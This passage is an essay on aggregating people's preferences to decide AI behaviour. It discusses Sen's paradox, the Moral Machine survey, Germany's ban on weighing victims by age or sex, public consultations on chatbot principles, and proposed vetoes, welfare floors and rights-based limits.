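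A shared answer can involve private matters when it is about the annotators themselves. Suppose the only annotators are Dora and Emil, two florists who work from home. The chatbot can publish Dora's address, Emil's address, or neither, and each florist has the right to decide between publishing their own address and publishing none. Dora most wants no address published, but she would rather have hers published than let Emil get the customers. Emil would like customers to find him, but he would enjoy Dora's annoyance at unexpected callers even more. Dora's right ranks no address above hers, both florists prefer publishing hers to publishing his, and Emil's right ranks his address above none. This is the same circle as in the book example, so Sen's theorem can apply to feedback training.

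However, it applies only to some preferences, and it doesn't support Mishra's further claim that any system trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. As with the book, no circle could form if Dora and Emil each had only a right to refuse, which here means keeping their own address out of the answer. Privacy rights are usually rights to refuse.

Mishra recommends that developers disclose the voting rule they use and build systems for particular groups instead of one system for everyone. Disclosure is a good idea whether or not Sen's theorem applies, since adding a refusal or a few paraphrases can change which answer wins. Separate systems would help groups that want different things for themselves, but they have the same weakness as Brodkey and colleagues' method when an answer harms someone outside the group.

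Suppose 60 per cent of annotators want a chatbot to reveal a woman's address. A rule could let her decide whether it does and still follow every preference that she and the annotators all share, so her complaint can be explained without an impossibility theorem. A method that consults only the annotators leaves out her preferences. If all of them want the address, the method counts their preference as unanimous, although she would have objected if asked.

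## Can public decisions about AI behaviour be limited by rights?

The people who train a chatbot can outvote a stranger who never learns of the vote. One remedy is to set limits that no vote about an AI system may cross, as a bill of rights limits a legislature. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed such limits, and some of the earliest were for self-driving cars.

### Choosing victims by age or sex

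The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and someone will die either way. In one scenario, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

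The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, whether they were crossing legally, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. Comparing many scenarios let the researchers estimate each factor's separate effect. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, which means they spared the young about 75 per cent of the time when the two groups faced each other. They had weaker preferences for women over men and executives over homeless people. Almost 493,000 visitors answered questions about themselves, and none of the nine preferences reversed when these visitors were divided by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion. Men, for example, also favoured sparing women, though less strongly than women did.

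Germany took a different view. In 2017 a government ethics commission issued rules for automated driving, and Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The transport ministry adopted the commission's recommendations, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. In 2021 the German parliament wrote a ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics into its law on autonomous driving.

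Awad and colleagues compared their results with the commission's rules. Both put human life before animal life. The public strongly favoured sacrificing a few people to save many, while the commission left open whether a car may do this. The two conflict over personal features, above all age. The researchers don't claim that public opinion should prevail, but they warn that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car kills children.

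A pensioner hit by a car because of his age can complain that his life was treated as worth less than other people's. A defender of the public's preference could answer that everyone who is old was once young, so a rule that favours the young gives each person the same protection over a whole life. That answer is fairly good for age, but it fails for sex and status, because most people never change sex and most executives will never be homeless. The case for a right is therefore stronger against preferences based on sex or status than against the preference for the young, although the German rule excludes them all.

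### What people choose when equality is an option

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose one group of victims or the other. The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people may also choose to treat both groups equally. They randomly assigned half of their 2,352 American and British participants to choose between saving men and saving women, and 87.7 per cent of that half saved the women. The other half could also choose equal treatment, and 97.9 per cent did.

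The third option did not mention killing, which may have made it more attractive. In a second study, Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Even so, 92.6 per cent chose it for gender and 84.7 per cent for social status. The exception was obeying the law, where 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who were crossing legally. In a third study, 89.9 per cent preferred to allow on the road a car that considered only things like the number of victims, rather than one that also considered who the victims were.

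Much of the conflict between the public and the German commission came from the choices the Moral Machine offered. Visitors showed whom they would sacrifice if they had to decide by age or sex, but most people would apparently rather not decide that way, a preference that a survey with only two answers can miss.

People may also choose equality because it sounds respectable, and Bigman and Gray concede that many who say they support it act otherwise. But the pensioner's complaint doesn't depend on the percentages, because even if 97.9 per cent had wanted cars to hit the old, he could still have asked what gave them the authority to decide that.

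### Turning the survey into a vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed using the Moral Machine's data to steer the car. They had about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people. Their system works in four steps:

1. Collect each person's comparisons.
2. Estimate from them how much weight that person gives to each feature of an accident, such as the number of victims and their ages.
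3. Average everybody's weights.
4. In an emergency, score the available outcomes with the average weights and pick the one with the highest score.

The last step counts as voting because of a theorem. In the model, the outcome with the highest score wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that meets requirements like those in May's theorem. The Borda rule and the other common voting rules meet them, so the averaging in step 3 determines the result whichever of these rules the car uses.

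The car would use this system only if it could not avoid the accident and the law did not settle what to do. The system could still break the German rule, even though the law appears to come first, because the rule bans a reason for choosing without prescribing a choice. Suppose the average weights give 1 point for sparing any person and 0.4 more for sparing a child, and the car must hit either a child or a pensioner. The law forbids the car to consider age but doesn't specify whom to hit, so the system takes over and spares the child, by 1.4 points to 1, because of age. To obey the rule, engineers would have to remove age from the weights before the car left the factory and check that the system wasn't using height or walking speed as a substitute.

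Noothigattu and colleagues claimed only that their system could make "credible" decisions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that they never equated credible decisions with ethical ones. They also don't argue that the voters have authority over the person in the road, who may never have visited the website.

Averaging also gives a minority less influence than its share of the population, and the gap widens the more it disagrees with the majority. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) models a population of two groups, in which everyone within a group has the same weights, and calculates how often the smaller group's choice prevails when the groups disagree. By its formulas, a group with 30 per cent of the people prevails in about 28 per cent of disputes if the groups disagree about a third of all choices, 26 per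 cent if they disagree about half, and only about 12.5 per cent if they disagree about five-sixths.

The result is worse if people exaggerate. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that moves the average exactly where it wants. The two groups do not always settle on stable reports, but when they do, the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues discuss picking one person at random and following that person's preferences instead. This would give the minority a 30 per cent chance of deciding and nobody a reason to lie, but a pedestrian's safety would depend on chance.

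### How two companies consulted the public

AI companies have also asked the public how chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. A constitution here is a list of written principles that a model uses during training to judge its own answers. Anthropic normally wrote the list itself. For the experiment, about 1,000 American adults cast more than 38,000 votes on statements about how an AI system should behave, and could add statements of their own.

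The software, Polis, grouped participants who voted alike and found two groups. It then scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed with it. Suppose one group has 70 per cent of the participants and the other has 30. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 20 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 72.5 per cent support overall but scores only 0.19. A statement that 65 per cent of each group supports scores 0.42 and ranks higher, although fewer people agree with it. This gives a minority far more influence than majority rule does. But the software forms the groups from people's votes, so someone who objects alone has no group of their own and doesn't gain this influence.

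About half of the resulting principles matched ideas in Anthropic's own list. The public's list put more emphasis on balanced information and on the needs of people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each list and found that the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias and was about equally capable. In 2024 Anthropic took a principle about disability from the experiment and added it to the constitution of its commercial models.

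The company kept control of much of the process. It screened out participants who knew little about AI, removed statements it judged hateful, irrelevant or unworkable, rewrote the rest as principles, and decided afterwards what to use. The scoring also removed statements that divided the two groups, including one that AI should put the common good before individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The public had therefore considered whether rights should limit collective decisions, but the procedure left the question out because people disagreed.

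OpenAI held a consultation in 2025 on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to contested requests and explained their rankings. OpenAI proposed changes where these rankings departed from the document, and its staff chose some of them to adopt.

Both companies also have rules that users can't change. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 contains a short list of hard constraints that apply whatever a user or business customer says, such as never helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec give each rule a level of authority. Users may alter a model's tone, for example, but not the ban on sexual content involving minors. The Model Spec also tells models not to give out private information about people, which would help the woman whose address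 a majority of annotators wanted to see.

In Hohfeld's terms, the woman then has something like an immunity against users and annotators, because neither can remove her protection, but not against the company, which can rewrite the document whenever it likes. Users who object to the rules can go elsewhere, which gives the company some standing to set terms for them. The woman can't leave in the same way, because she was never a customer.

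### A veto for groups of voters

A consultation could give the people who lose a way to block the result. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, designed a rule for deciding which options society should refuse to consider, leaving the choice among the rest for later. Each voter ranks the options and also marks those she finds acceptable. A group blocks an option if two conditions hold:

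- No member of the group finds it acceptable.
- The share of options that every member prefers to it is greater than 1 minus the group's share of the voters.

With ten voters and ten options, the second condition works out as follows.

| Size of the group | Options that all members must prefer to the one they block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10, which is impossible because there are only 9 others |
| 2 | 9 |
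| 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 |

Two or more people who all rank an option last can therefore block it, but one person can't. The rule gives each group veto power in proportion to its size, so 30 per cent of the voters can rule out up to about 30 per cent of the options. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1981 that no rule can give groups more veto power than this without sometimes excluding every option. For example, if each of ten voters could rule out more than a tenth of the options, together they could rule out all of them.

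A lone voter can block the option she ranks last only if there are more options than voters. With ten voters, adding an eleventh option gives her a veto, even if the new option has nothing to do with her objection. In a national consultation on four possible answers, a group needs more than a quarter of the country to block the answer it likes least, so the woman who is hiding from her former husband would need a great many people to join her.

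The pink walls show even more clearly how this veto differs from a right. With only two options, a group can block one only if it contains more than half the voters, so the owner cannot block white. If her four neighbours find pink unacceptable, they can block it, and the rule for protecting minorities then forbids her to keep her own walls pink. The rule depends on how many people object and how strongly, regardless of whose walls they are.

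Dong and colleagues also propose a variant that divides the size of the objecting group by the number of people who find the option acceptable, instead of by the whole electorate. If nine voters out of ten accept an option and the tenth ranks it last of ten options, her share is one-ninth rather than one-tenth, which is enough for her to block it alone. Unlike the original rule, the variant also excludes every option that fewer than half the voters accept.

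Researchers tested several decision rules on five datasets, one of simulated elections and four from surveys of real people. They measured how often simple majority approval let through an option that a minority had enough veto power to block, and how often the veto rule let through an option that fewer than half the voters accepted.

| Subject | Decisions | Majority approval let through an option that a minority could block | Veto rule let through an option without majority approval |
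|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers to ethical questions | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Priority for kidney transplants | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Driving policies from the Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

In the 600 simulated elections, majority approval failed the minority 115 times. The variant passed both tests in all five sets. In the election data, the original rule typically let through an option that only about 4 per cent of voters accepted, so it needs an addition like the variant's.

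These tests are useful for checking whether the rules work as their designers intended, but they measure protection by the designers' own definition. They also depend on voters being honest. A group of neighbours who merely dislike pink could mark it as unacceptable, and the rule would treat their annoyance the same as the fear of someone in danger.

### A floor under each person's welfare

A designer can limit how much anyone may lose instead of giving people a veto. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to train an AI system to maximise total welfare without letting anyone's welfare fall below a chosen floor. They measure welfare relative to a system that answers at random, so a floor of zero means that nobody is worse off than they would be with random answers.

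Suppose a chatbot can either give out a woman's address or withhold it. If it gives the address, 99 other people gain 1 unit each and she loses 50. Without a floor, the chatbot always gives it. Compared with a coin toss, each of the 99 gains half a unit and she loses 25, so the total is 24.5 units higher. Now suppose everyone has a floor of zero, meaning that nobody may do worse than under the coin toss. The chatbot then gives the address exactly half the time, because a higher rate would put her below the floor and a lower rate would put the others below it.

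An ordinary welfare sum produces the same result if people who would otherwise fall below their floor count for more, so the method's limit on harm is equivalent to a set of weights. In this example, her losses count 1.98 times as much as other people's gains, which makes the two sides exactly equal.

A coin toss is poor protection for someone in danger, and a designer could raise her floor and lower the others'. But the floor applies to a person's total welfare from everything the system does. Suppose the woman also uses the chatbot for medical questions and gains 30 units from its answers. Her total is now 5 units above zero even if the chatbot always reveals her address, so the floor no longer protects her. A right over her address would still protect her, however much the chatbot helped her in other ways.

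Wojtowicz and colleagues tried the method on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. The plain welfare sum, standard training on feedback, and a lottery that follows one person's preferences each left some people worse off than random answers would have. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people, as one would expect of any serious protection for people with unusual needs.

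These results assume that a fixed list of features captures what people care about. If the list omits privacy, a person can lose it without the calculation counting the loss as a harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives power to whoever sets the floors, and they leave open who that should be. They reply that ordinary feedback training already distributes harm through its choice of annotators, only less visibly. This is a good reason to publish the floors, but it does not justify giving any particular person or group the power to set them.

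### Commitments that no preference can change

A third proposal sets limits that don't depend on preferences. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems should not follow aggregated human preferences, because majorities often hold harmful or mistaken views. Roughly 30 per cent of adults worldwide, for example, think that bringing up a child properly requires physical punishment. Kazeev and Phan want every system to meet four minimum commitments. Its goal should be competence, meaning success at solving the user's actual problem, and it should pursue that goal within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

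The limits work like Nozick's side constraints, in that a system may not break one to get a better result. A chatbot may not exaggerate a drug's benefits to a patient, even if doing so would get her to take the drug and recover. If it can't help without breaking a constraint, it refuses. Within these limits, Kazeev and Phan would let systems adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as how much weight to give family duty against personal ambition.

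But these duties govern how an AI system should behave in general, and they leave large gaps in the protection of individuals. A chatbot that tells a violent man where his former wife lives gives an accurate and honest answer, and whether it breaks the law depends on the country. Kazeev and Phan even treat one privacy right as a problem for their floor. European law lets people ask search engines to remove some results about them, and Kazeev and Phan regard the missing results as a kind of incompleteness that conflicts with honesty. They advise companies to obey such laws as narrowly as they legally can and to disclose that they are doing so.

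A similar gap appears with equality. Kazeev and Phan's test lets a system adapt to local values on a question if no outside standard shows one side to be correct and neither side breaches the floor. They say no such standard exists for views about gender roles. A chatbot could then apparently advise a family on the assumption that daughters should obey their brothers, without saying anything false or unlawful. Kazeev and Phan object to systems that reproduce misogyny, but to exclude this advice they need a principle that daughters have the same standing as sons, which isn't among the four commitments.

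They answer the charge that their floor is undemocratic by distinguishing whether a procedure is legitimate from whether it produces good norms. They note that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that what companies call the public's preferences are those of whichever annotators the companies paid. Both points are true, but neither shows that a committee of researchers has the standing to write the floor. They also suggest that developers publish each version of the floor with reasons and let affected communities and regulators challenge it. This helps more, though somebody would still have to rule on the challenges.

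### Leaving personal matters to each user

Some questions about AI behaviour don't need a common answer. One person can ask a chatbot for blunt criticism and another for gentle encouragement, and neither has to read what the other receives. If Prude and Lewd each had a chatbot, Prude could tell his to avoid sexual themes and Lewd could ask his for more of them. A setting that only the user can change comes close to the private sphere that Mill and Sen had in mind.

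Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that predicting what one user wants does not show that a system represents a population's disagreements. The warning is fair for shared questions, such as what a chatbot should tell everyone about a political party. It matters much less for private questions, because the user needs control over her own answers and nobody has to represent her.

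User choice works best in matters where it gives the least protection, such as the tone of an answer or what appears on someone's own screen. It can't settle whether an AI should give out another person's address or whom a self-driving car should hit. The company also decides which settings exist. If it removes one, the user loses a convenience the company had allowed her, unless a contract or a law gave her a claim to it.

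### Using rights only where the public disagrees

Developers could follow public opinion where the public broadly agrees and use a list of rights only where it doesn't. This has some appeal because agreement seems to make a limit unnecessary, and people who can't agree on a policy may still accept that everyone has certain rights.

Rights that apply only when the public is divided can settle those cases, but they can't limit what the public may decide. In the Moral Machine survey, none of the social groups that Awad and colleagues compared reversed the preference for saving women over men. That would count as broad agreement, so the car would hit the man. He needs a right against such treatment most when nearly everyone is content to sacrifice him, but the right would apply only if the public were more divided.

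### Who may set the limits?

The German rule has the strongest democratic basis of the limits described here. Experts drafted it, but an elected parliament enacted a version of it after public debate. It applies to every road user and a later parliament can repeal it, so Waldron would have little to object to. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their limits themselves. Some of these may be just as wise, but the people they affect did not choose who wrote them.

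In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose letting the public take part at every stage of an AI system's development, starting with the decision whether to build it. They count everyone the system affects as a stakeholder, including people who never use it. Where the subject is too technical for most people, organisations could speak for them. They also want a democratic process to decide how much each group's preferences should count, perhaps a council of citizens with expert advisers.

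This would be a real improvement for the woman in hiding, because a charity for victims of domestic violence could explain the danger before the annotators started work. But her side could only argue its case, not block the decision, and if the council decided against her she would be in the same position as before. Giving the council the last word also raises the old question of who chose its members.

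In 2014 the European Union's highest court held that a person can ask a search engine to remove certain results that appear under her name, and in 2016 the Union's legislators included a right to erasure in its data protection regulation. She can make the request herself, without persuading other users or belonging to a large enough group. If the company refuses, a regulator or a court can review the decision. The right has exceptions, so a politician can't use it to hide a bribery conviction from voters.
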